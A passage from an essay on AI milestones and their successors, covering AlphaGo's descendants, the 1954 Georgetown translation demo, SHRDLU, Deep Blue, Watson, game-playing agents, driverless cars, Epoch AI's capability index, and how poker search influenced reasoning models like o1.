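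Some of the AlphaGo team did work on later projects. The 2016 AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, and the author lists of later papers give a rough measure of how much of the team joined each project. The AlphaFold 2 entry comes from *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

| System | Kept from AlphaGo | Dropped or replaced | Authors shared with AlphaGo's paper |
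|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | networks for moves and results (now one), tree search, self-play | human games, fast games to the end, hand-designed inputs | 10 of 17 |
| AlphaZero | the same | everything specific to Go except the rules | 9 of 13 |
| MuZero | the same, with self-play only in board games | rules inside the search | 8 of 12 |
| AlphaTensor | network for moves and results, tree search, learning from its own games | opponent; listing of all moves; network design | 4 of 13 |
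| AlphaDev | network for moves and results, tree search, learning from its own games | opponent; network design | 3 of 30 |
| AlphaEvolve | automatic scoring of attempts | networks, tree search, learning by play | 0 of 18 |
| AlphaFold 2 | deep learning in general | tree search, self-play, reward | 3 of 34 |

The AlphaFold 2 paper shares three authors with the AlphaGo paper, all senior figures: Hassabis, Koray Kavukcuoglu and David Silver, who led AlphaGo. Authorship is a crude measure, since it misses advice and shared software, but it agrees with the technical comparison. AlphaGo's closest technical descendants share the most authors with it, while AlphaFold 2 was largely the work of other people.

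Hassabis stresses confidence as the link between AlphaGo and DeepMind's later work. He writes that he knew from the moment of victory in Seoul that the technology was ready for scientific problems, and that DeepMind started with protein folding. This is first-hand evidence about why the company chose the project, though he wrote it a decade later and had an interest in telling a tidy story. The victory may also have made it easier to get money for research with no quick commercial return, but Hassabis gives no figures, and a company as rich as Google might have paid for it anyway.

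AlphaGo may therefore have helped AlphaFold come sooner, and from DeepMind rather than somewhere else. But AlphaFold is poor evidence that the technique that won at Go was general. Someone who predicted a breakthrough in biology in 2016 because self-play and search had beaten Lee Sedol would have been right that one was coming, even though those methods didn't produce it.

### What the successful transfers had in common

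AlphaGo's own method worked only where a computer could make attempts and score them without human help. A board game has a winner, AlphaTensor's block either reaches zero or does not, and AlphaDev's programs either sort the test lists or fail. Novikov and colleagues call automatic scoring AlphaEvolve's key advantage but also a limitation, because relying on it rules out tasks that need experiments by hand.

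These systems also needed to make many attempts quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second, a rate no laboratory robot could match. MuZero depended less on known rules, but it still needed ten years of play for each Atari game. The version designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames a game, or more than five weeks of continuous play.

A system learns little from a score that arrives only after complete success. AlphaTensor lost points for each extra move and AlphaDev got credit for partly correct output, so even a slightly better attempt earned a higher score. Montezuma's Revenge gives no such intermediate feedback, and MuZero learned nothing useful from it, although the game runs as fast as other Atari games and keeps score automatically.

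Someone also had to turn each problem into a game, which took more effort the further the task was from Go. To move from Go to chess, DeepMind mostly removed parts of its existing system. For matrix multiplication and sorting, it had to invent the game, design a new network and, for AlphaTensor, create artificial training examples. AlphaZero appeared less than two years after the Seoul match, while the first of these results outside games took six and a half years, appearing in October 2022.

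A technique can spread in this way without a famous victory. Silver and colleagues note in their 2016 paper that Monte Carlo tree search had already moved from Go to scheduling, planning and other problems while Go programs that used it were still losing to professionals. Its spread depended on what the technique needed to work, which a victory over a champion would not have changed.

These conditions come from projects that DeepMind chose to publish. If it also tried the method without success on other tasks with exact rules and automatic scores, there may be no record of it. The conditions are therefore more useful for ruling out tasks than for predicting where the method will succeed. Climate modelling and the analysis of complex diseases, the two applications that Hassabis hoped for in 2016, both meet them poorly, since nobody can run the real climate or a patient's illness millions of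 times and score the results. AlphaFold avoided this problem in biology by learning from an archive of known protein structures, which laboratories had spent decades working out one at a time.

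## Which celebrated systems left few successors, or waited years for them?

AlphaGo had an unusually productive series of successors. Other systems that drew as much attention had no successors, or decades passed before anyone did the same job well. Some had demonstrated less than their audiences thought. Others met all their sponsors' goals, so nobody paid for another version. In a few cases the task turned out to be much harder outside the test, or a different method eventually did it better.

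### Six rules for translating Russian

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English. One came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." IBM had built the system with Georgetown University, and newspapers across the United States ran the story on their front pages. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins thinks no other event has brought the field so much influential publicity.

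Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that computers might be translating in important areas of several languages in "five, perhaps three, years". He also guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The program demonstrated had six rules and a dictionary of 250 words, stems and endings.

The rules let the program keep the Russian word order, swap two words, choose a translation by looking at what came before or after, leave a word out, or add one. Code numbers in the dictionary triggered the rules. For example, Russian puts "general" first in "major general". The entry for the second word, "major", carried the code 110, which made the program look back for a 21. The entry for "general" had a 21, so the program printed the two words in reverse order.

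Each rule chose between at most two translations, based only on neighbouring words. The sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and the program did not distinguish nouns from verbs. Most of the sentences were about chemistry, and Hutchins judges that a larger dictionary would have let the program translate many more like "Starch is produced by mechanical method out of potatoes". But the dozen or so on politics, law and other general subjects, which reporters preferred to quote, depended on dictionary entries that the team had written specifically for them.

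Dostert called the program a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. The Wrights went on to improve their aircraft, but Georgetown's researchers studied the program's codes for a few months and then abandoned the approach.

The demonstration did raise money. The Central Intelligence Agency gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years, through the National Science Foundation, and later almost $1.5 million more. Research also began at several other universities and in the Soviet Union. A Soviet program of 1956 was small too, with 952 English words and 1,073 Russian ones, but its designers kept the grammar separate from the dictionary and recorded each word's part of speech. This let them extend it to new subjects, which suggests that the American program's problem was its design more than its size.

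### Ten years later

In October 1963 the government agencies funding this research asked for a committee to review it. The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966), found that no computer had produced a useful translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that none was likely to do so soon. When Georgetown tried to produce usable translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, and the process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

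The committee printed samples from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. One system translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and another translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". ALPAC also reported a 1965 experiment in which people read technical documents translated by the US Air Force's system. The table compares their results with those of people who read human translations.

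| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited by people | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited by people | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Judging by these figures, the raw output was unpleasant to read but still useful. The stronger argument against it was economic, because human translators were plentiful. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

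ALPAC also compared some sentences from the 1954 experiment with the new samples and found the older ones more readable. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison unfair, because the 1954 program only had to translate sentences its makers had chosen, while the later systems were given an article that nobody had prepared for them. He is right, and the use of chosen sentences also explains why the demonstration had misled people. Anyone who measured progress from it would have seen ten years of decline, although the programs had become far more capable.

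According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. Georgetown's project had already lost its funding in 1963, after installing working systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and at a European atomic research centre in Italy. The system shown in Georgetown's famous demonstration had no descendant, but Peter Toma, who left the project in 1962, drew on one version of its later software for a forerunner of SYSTRAN, which became one of the longest-lived commercial translation programs.

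Machine translation did eventually succeed, but several decades after Dostert's deadline and with methods that learned from examples instead of hand-written rules. In the late 1980s IBM researchers began building systems that learned from large collections of translated text, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, and in 2016 Google started moving its translation service to neural networks.

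### A conversation about toy blocks

John Pierce, who chaired ALPAC, wanted future research to be done on a large scale because miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive". Two years after ALPAC's report, Terry Winograd, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began work on SHRDLU, which became the most admired miniature model. The program held typed conversations about coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on a screen, and moved them with a simulated arm.

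Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* starts from the belief that a computer needs to understand a subject to deal sensibly with language about it. His program's subject was a table of blocks, small enough for the program to have complete information about it. When a user told the program to find a block taller than the one being held and put it into the box, the program worked out which block "it" meant and printed its interpretation. It could also answer questions about what it had done earlier and why.

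SHRDLU's grammar and word definitions were small programs that could call on one another. "Pick up", for example, was defined as a sequence of steps such as grasping an object and raising the hand. Given "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", SHRDLU could check whether a blue pyramid was standing on a block before choosing a reading of the sentence. *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm* (Wilks, 1974) explains that this impressed people so much because earlier AI programs could handle only short, stereotyped sentences, while linguists' systems had no means of reasoning about the world.

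Yet by December 1974 Winograd had stopped working on SHRDLU and begun a new system based on entirely different principles. Wilks found this odd, since nobody had shown in print that the old system was fundamentally wrong, and he attributed the change partly to fashion. But he also gave good reasons to think that SHRDLU would not have extended to ordinary English. Its vocabulary was only about 175 words. Its definition of "pick up" described the movements of the toy arm, which would not help it interpret a sentence about someone who picks up their bags and runs for a train. Wilks also doubted that its rules could distinguish between "block" meaning a toy and "block" meaning a mental block.

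Facts about the blocks also followed from one another with certainty, which is rare in everyday life. In Wilks's example, "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall", readers know at once that "several" means the women, because people who have been shot are likely, but not certain, to fall.

The mathematician James Lighthill (1973) made a more general criticism in a gloomy review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued that programs for toy worlds worked only when their programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about those worlds, and that the number of possible combinations exploded as this knowledge grew. A vocabulary of 175 words contains about 15,000 pairs, while one of 17,500 words contains about 153 million. Most pairs would need no special treatment, but even a small share of them would be too many for a programmer to work through.

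William Woods built a system similar to SHRDLU that answered questions about Moon rocks. He and Terry Winograd, who built SHRDLU, both argued that their designs were essentially equivalent. Wilks considered Woods's system one of the most robust in actual use, and also mentions a program that talked about tic-tac-toe. These projects applied the approach to other narrow subjects but did not show that it could work on a broad one.

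Winograd later left AI to study how people use computers. In a 2000 interview (Vendelø, 2002, *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*), he recalled heated arguments in his student days about whether a computer would need full logical understanding to recognise speech. By 2000, statistics and processing power had made dictation programs up to 90% accurate without such understanding. He said nobody had mentioned statistics during his years at the MIT laboratory. His own goal of a computer that could discuss things in ordinary English turned out to be achievable, but with methods that SHRDLU did not contain.

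### Why nobody built Deep Blue II

Deep Blue used 480 specialised chips that could only generate chess moves and score positions. A conventional IBM supercomputer with 30 processors directed them, and together they could examine up to 200 million positions a second. Feng-hsiung Hsu had started designing such chips as a student at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985, and IBM hired him in 1989. Kasparov beat the first version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, so the team built a better chip and beat him the following year.

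Kasparov asked for another match against Deep Blue, but IBM declined, and the machine's two cabinets ended up in museums. IBM had wanted to show what its computers could do. After the victory, a rematch would have brought little extra publicity and some risk of losing.

The chips were probably a dead end anyway. Each could recognise about 8,000 patterns on the board, and the team could change how much a pattern counted, but it had to make a new chip to add a new kind of pattern. A programmer using ordinary software could try one in an afternoon, on processors that got faster every year. The chess machine Hydra also used special hardware, but Rybka soon surpassed the best humans without it.

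Deep Blue's basic approach of searching ahead and scoring the resulting positions therefore survived in other people's software. The supercomputer that directed the chips was a commercial product, which IBM also sold for work such as weather forecasting. AI researchers lost interest in chess. According to Plaat, they turned to Go as the new grand test and left further progress in chess largely to hobbyists and small companies.

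### From a quiz show to a cancer clinic

IBM planned to commercialise its next contest machine, Watson. In February 2011 Watson beat the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, winning $77,147 to Ken Jennings's $24,000 and Brad Rutter's $21,600. The same week, IBM and the speech-software company Nuance announced that they would adapt Watson for medicine. They expected the first products within two years.

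For each clue, Watson searched a large store of text, collected many possible answers and ran hundreds of tests on them, such as checking whether a candidate was the right kind of thing or fitted the dates. A formula combined the results into a confidence score, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if the score was high enough. Training on thousands of old clues with known answers had set the weight of each test in the formula. Most of those answers were also the titles of Wikipedia articles.

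Cancer medicine had no such archive. Patients' records are full of abbreviations, gaps and contradictions, experts may disagree about the best treatment, and the outcome may not be clear for years. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began a project with IBM in 2012 and had spent more than $62 million on it when the university's auditors reported in 2016. Its doctors were still not using the system to treat patients. But the auditors examined contracts and spending, so their report is better evidence of a badly run project than of inaccurate software.

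In 2018 the health news site STAT reported more direct evidence from internal IBM documents about a different product, Watson for Oncology. According to the documents, it had given "unsafe and incorrect" advice, and doctors had trained it on a small number of invented patients instead of real cases. By then IBM had spent about $4 billion on companies that held health data. In 2022 it agreed to sell most of this business to an investment firm, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

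Watson's quiz victory was genuine because its makers had not seen the clues, whereas the makers of the 1954 demonstration knew its sentences in advance. But the victory was little evidence that Watson would succeed in medicine, where the questions were different and nobody could supply the thousands of reliable answers that its method needed. IBM still uses the name in its watsonx products, launched in 2023, but these run large language models and have little in common with the program that played *Jeopardy!*.

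### Two champions of video games

Video games seemed a natural next step after Go. The player sees only part of the map, chooses among thousands of actions, and must keep acting for most of an hour. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions at the team game Dota 2, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games.

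The program had trained by self-play for ten months and accumulated about 45,000 years of play. OpenAI had also simplified the game by limiting players to 17 of its 117 characters, which removed many combinations of abilities. OpenAI retired the program from competition after these games, so it never faced champions at the full game.

In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar won all ten games against two professional players of StarCraft II, a war game. Critics pointed out that it could see every visible part of the map at once and issue commands in bursts faster than any human could. When DeepMind made a new version move its view around the map like a human player, one of the professionals beat it in a live game. By October 2019, DeepMind had trained versions under tighter limits that ranked above 99.8% of active players. DeepMind stopped there, too, although the very best players could still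 have ranked higher.

Both companies wanted to find out whether self-play and large amounts of computing power could handle long, complicated games, and neither had promised a product. After 2019 they had their answer. Building a stronger player would have been expensive and taught them less, so the projects ended mainly because the companies were satisfied. No one knows how hard it would have been to add the missing characters or beat the remaining 0.2% of players.

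Parts of the work were useful elsewhere. OpenAI used Rapid, the training system behind OpenAI Five, to teach a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers, and later to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The hand practised in simulation, with friction, weights and sizes that varied at random, so that its skills would transfer to real objects. OpenAI closed its robotics group within two years of the Rubik's Cube result, which shows that reuse does not guarantee lasting progress either. In 2023, DeepMind published a StarCraft benchmark for programs that learn only from recorded games. AlphaStar's training also included opponents designed solely to find weaknesses in the main player, much like the programs that later beat KataGo.

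### Sixty miles without a driver

Among systems that did eventually have successors, the longest gap was in driverless cars. In 2000 the US Congress set a goal for a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to operate without a crew by 2015. To speed up progress, DARPA, the military's research agency, offered a $1 million prize for a robot vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. In March 2004 the best of the 15 starters travelled a little over seven miles.

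Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. Its team leader, Sebastian Thrun, had written the chess program NeuroChess ten years before. In November 2007 DARPA held a third contest on the streets of a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other robots and human drivers. Six of 11 finished a course of about 60 miles, and Carnegie Mellon's car won.

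DARPA then ended its contests, having shown that cars could drive themselves. Google hired Thrun and several other contestants and started its own project in 2009. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. The public could first hail a car with nobody at the wheel in October 2020, 13 years after the contest at the air base. Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, opened the service in part of Phoenix, Arizona. The army had long since missed its 2015 target.

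The 2007 course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, but it differed from public roads even more in how often a car could acceptably fail. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet covers *n* miles without a death, a standard rule of thumb puts its true death rate per mile below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show by this test alone that it was no worse than human drivers, a fleet would have to travel 3/1.2 × 100 million miles, or 250 million, without a death. The six finishers at the air base covered about 360 miles between them, which showed that a car could drive itself but almost nothing about whether it could do so safely enough to carry the public.

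Some companies never got through this stage. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving division two years later. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise. A Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service 14 months later.

Waymo continued, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Baidu's service in China had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025. Both companies still limit their cars to areas they have prepared for, and their staff can remotely advise a car that cannot work out how to proceed. But this is a real industry, and it grew out of the contests through its people and partly through its equipment. Most of the cars that finished in 2007 used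 a spinning laser scanner from a company whose founder had entered the earlier desert races.

### Dead ends, delays and the choice of cases

In most of these cases, work on the program or machine ended but work on the task continued. Georgetown's dictionary codes, SHRDLU's hand-written definitions and Deep Blue's chips led to little further development, but computers now translate, converse and play chess far better than those systems did. Driverless taxis took longer than their backers expected, though they kept much of the original approach. The medical version of Watson failed as a business, but that does not settle what other software can do for cancer patients. The experiments with StarCraft and Dota 2 remain unfinished.

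When progress stalls, it can be impossible to tell at the time whether it will resume. A list of failures written in 1975 would have included machine translation, and one from 2010 might well have included TD-Gammon's method of self-play. Driverless cars could reasonably have been listed as late as 2019. Some of today's apparent dead ends may also turn out to be delays, but nobody can say which.

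These cases are also a poor guide to how often milestones disappoint, because they were chosen for their missing or late successors. A selection of chess, Go and protein folding would just as easily give the opposite impression. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need a list of milestones compiled as they happened, before anyone knew what would follow.

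## Did specialised successes feed the gains of general-purpose models?

General-purpose models have improved quickly since 2023, and some of their developers say that game-playing programs helped. If so, milestones like AlphaGo's mattered well beyond their own tasks. Judging the claim requires knowing how fast general models have improved and where their methods came from.

### How steady has the progress been?

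A single benchmark can't track language models for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects test results, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

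C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. If α is 2, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a model 1 unit more capable should score 88%, and a model 2 units more capable 98%. After that, even a large improvement hardly changes the score.

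A computer estimates the difficulties by adjusting every C, D and α together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person.

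| Model | Developer | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162 |

Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the scores of record-setting models. The line for models without extended reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year. It starts 4.7 points above the first line, a jump worth about nine months of progress at the old rate, which is very small by AI Impacts' standard of ten years. The change in the rate of progress mattered much more, as it did with the superconducting ceramic of 1987.

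When Epoch AI took its scores on September 1, 2026, no model had passed Claude Fable 5, though two models from July, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had come within 1.5 points of it. The trend line had reached 165 by then, so the best model was about two months behind it. A pause of that length is not unusual. According to Epoch AI, o1 held the lead for a little over three months and GPT-4 for about a year. If the trend has continued, a record-setting model released in early December should score about 169, with a 90% range of 165 to 175.

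General progress has therefore been fairly steady, with one speed-up, though it is less clear how broad that speed-up was. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear speed-up in three of four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning exercises that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, but this measure had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that sped up draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. AlphaGo's method had also transferred best to tasks that could be scored automatically.

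The timing is uncertain too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and estimated gains of about 8 points a year before April and 15 after. A sample of a few dozen models at most is too small to date a change to the month. But if April is right, something besides reasoning models was already contributing to the speed-up.

A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Because the index rewards breadth, a highly specialised model can score low however good it is at its own task.

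### Text prediction and scale

A language model first learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Its penalty is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the one that came next. If p was 0.25, the penalty is 1.39, and if p was 0.5, it is 0.69. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty over a very large amount of text. No one has to label the examples, because the text already includes the word that comes next. Shannon studied the same task in 1951, a year after his chess paper, by asking people to guess the next letter of English sentences.

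OpenAI improved its early models largely by doing more of this. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic without separate training for any of these tasks. Noam Brown, now at OpenAI, made his name with poker programs, so he had more reason than most to credit games. But in *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, Brown (2026) attributes AI's progress since 2019 mainly to more data and computing power.

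The network design behind general-purpose language models came from specialised research. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to do machine translation, and tested it mainly on English to German and English to French. Machine translation, which had badly disappointed its sponsors after the Georgetown demonstration, arguably contributed more to language models than chess or Go did. But the transformer's introduction involved no famous victory, and it became important because it trained efficiently on large amounts of text.

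Success in games may even have delayed language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a 2024 interview, Brown recalls that reinforcement learning with neural networks was fashionable from about 2015 to 2019. AlphaGo had first learned from human games, but many researchers saw that as an impurity, and AlphaZero's success without them strengthened this view. Brown thinks the enthusiasm for learning from scratch partly explains why few people outside OpenAI paid attention to training on huge amounts of human text. His colleague Ilge Akkaya had joined OpenAI's robotics team because she thought robots were the way to general intelligence.

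After GPT-3 succeeded without reinforcement learning, many researchers lost interest in the technique, but it was later used to refine language models. In 2017 OpenAI published a training algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which it tested on Atari games and simulated robots and later used for OpenAI Five. In 2022 the company applied the same algorithm to GPT-3, with rewards based on which answers people preferred. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT.

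The link here is direct, because the same algorithm was used first in games and then in language models. But it mostly trained language models to follow instructions and make better use of what they had already learned from text. Games were also a convenient place to test the algorithm, and OpenAI would have had it even if its Dota program had lost to the world champions.

### What poker showed about thinking time

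The stronger case that general-purpose models drew on game-playing systems rests on the use of computation during play. AlphaGo used its networks to guide a search before each move, while early language models started answering immediately and used about the same amount of computation for each word, however hard the question. Brown saw this difference unusually clearly because of his work on poker programs.

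Search is harder in poker than in Go because players hide their cards, so a program can't find the best play by looking only at what might happen next. For example, suppose Ann sees how a coin has landed and Bob doesn't. Ann can stop the game, receiving 50 cents for heads or paying 50 cents for tails, or she can make Bob guess. If he guesses wrong, she wins a dollar from him, and if he guesses right, she loses a dollar to him. If Bob considers only the guess, he might as well choose at random. But then Ann can stop whenever she sees heads and make him guess whenever she sees tails, which earns her 25 cents a game on average. Bob breaks even only if he guesses tails three times out of four. If the payments for stopping were reversed, he would have to guess heads three times out of four, so his best strategy depends on the payments for stopping even though Ann has already decided not to stop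 when he guesses.

In 2015 Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four professionals to two-player Texas hold'em with no limit on bets. Over 80,000 hands, its program Claudico lost an average of 9.1 big blinds (compulsory bets that set the stakes) per 100 hands. Brown recalls that poker research had become a contest to compute ever larger strategies in advance.

The group's next program, Libratus, did much more computing during play. *Libratus* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes how the program first solved a simplified version of the game to get a rough overall strategy, or blueprint. During a hand, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the current situation while making sure that the opponent could not profit from earlier choices, which is the problem in the coin game. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) found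 that repeating this calculation as the hand progressed left far less for a perfect opponent to exploit.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading poker specialists. Carnegie Mellon University reports that it won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. That was almost 24 big blinds per 100 hands better than Claudico's result, though the opponents were not all the same. Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project with Brown, said that the techniques were not specific to poker.

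Pluribus followed in 2019 and beat leading professionals at the six-player game. It looked only a few steps ahead instead of working through to the end of the hand. Its opponents in the main online tournament were 13 champions who had each won more than $1 million at poker, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*. Carnegie Mellon University gives the computing costs:

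| Program | Game | Preparation | Processor cores during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, 2017 | two players | about 15 million core hours | 1,400 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | six players | 12,400 core hours | 28 |

The preparation needed for a harder form of the game fell by a factor of about 1,200 in two years. This large gain on the same task came from a better method rather than more hardware.

VentureBeat reports Brown's claim that letting Libratus think for 20 seconds improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. The figure is presumably an extrapolation, since probably nobody built the larger model. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he puts the range at 1,000 to 100,000 times across poker, the card game Hanabi and the negotiation game Diplomacy. Even at the low end, adding thinking time would be a much more efficient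 way to improve a system than enlarging it.

### From poker to o1

Before he joined OpenAI, Brown said publicly that language models needed something similar. In an interview with Imbue (2023), an AI company, he pointed out that researchers were scaling up the training of language models while the computing used for each answer stayed fixed. He added that the ways of using extra computing in poker and Go had always been fairly specific to the game, and that a truly general way would "unlock a lot of potential". These remarks are better evidence than his later recollections because he made them 19 months before o1 appeared, so he could not have fitted them to the result.

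OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to write out its working, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. The company has kept most details private, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published how it trained a similar model, R1-Zero. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program gives each a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to this quantity:

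advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training shifts the model towards the kind of reasoning that led to right answers. As training went on, R1-Zero's answers became longer and more accurate.

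Text prediction had to produce a fairly capable model before reasoning training could help much. If a model tries a question 16 times in training and every answer is wrong, it learns nothing from that question. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem will get at least one right answer in 16 tries 81% of the time, but a model with a 0.01% chance will do so only 0.16% of the time. Brown told Latent Space that reasoning training would have gained almost nothing with GPT-2, and these odds may explain why.

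o1 did not use the poker programs' algorithms or code. Hunter Lightman, another member of the o1 team, told Sequoia Capital that he became convinced when an early model in the project outscored all of OpenAI's purpose-built mathematics systems. The model had also begun to backtrack from its mistakes and try another approach, which Lightman had not expected from a program that predicts one word at a time. Brown had been discussing with colleagues how to build in this behaviour, and it appeared once the model could think for longer. Lightman remembers Brown repeatedly asking why they didn't simply let the model take more time.

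Brown's influence on o1 is therefore well documented, but he wasn't the only source of the idea. In late 2021 he told Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, that a general method of reasoning would take a long time to find. Sutskever thought it might not be so hard, and Brown later learned that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on reinforcement learning for language models. Many of them valued reinforcement learning as a way to get more out of limited data, whereas Brown's experience in games had taught him to value thinking time. Brown's poker work did not start this research, but it seems to have affected which part OpenAI pushed hardest.

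Researchers outside OpenAI had found individual parts of this approach. In 2022 a Google team showed that large models solved more problems when prompts included worked examples with the steps written out. The benchmark score of Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics, rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when it answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer. According to Brown's lecture, the benefit of this voting levelled off before 100 attempts.

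DeepSeek released its full reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. R1 scored 140 on the ECI, compared with 143 for o1. DeepSeek had seen that o1 worked, so its success was not fully independent, but a company without Brown or the AlphaGo team could evidently put the method together quickly. Latent Space's interviewers also mention DeepSeek's finding that Monte Carlo tree search, a central part of AlphaGo, had not helped much.

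Self-play has been even harder to carry over. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, it moves towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Brown warns that this guarantee disappears outside such games, and that the same kind of self-play in a subject like mathematics would lead to strange behaviour. For instance, a program that sets problems for a copy of itself could win by making them tedious instead of instructive.

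### Mathematics changes hands

Mathematics offers the best comparison of specialised and general systems, because both worked on the same problems within a few years. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, and its design fits that description. AlphaProof works in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. It treats proving as a game in which the position is the list of statements still to prove, a move is a Lean command, and the game ends when the list is empty. A neural network suggests commands and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search in the style of AlphaZero explores those commands. When a command splits a statement into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, so the search judges the position by its hardest part.

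Go programs had an unlimited supply of practice games, but mathematicians had written relatively few problems in Lean. So DeepMind used a version of its general-purpose model Gemini to translate about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal statements, with many variants of each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove every statement. Even a bad translation was useful practice, because a false statement can be disproved. For the hardest competition problems, AlphaProof also generated variations of each problem and trained on them until it could solve the original.

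Its partner, AlphaGeometry 2, combined a language model with a rule-based program that derived everything it could from a diagram. When that did not produce a proof, the language model suggested an extra point or line. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved completely. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

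A year later, two general-purpose language models reached the gold standard.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Points needed for gold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Form of the problems | Lean, translated by people | ordinary language | ordinary language |
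| Time | up to three days for one problem | two sessions of 4.5 hours | two sessions of 4.5 hours |

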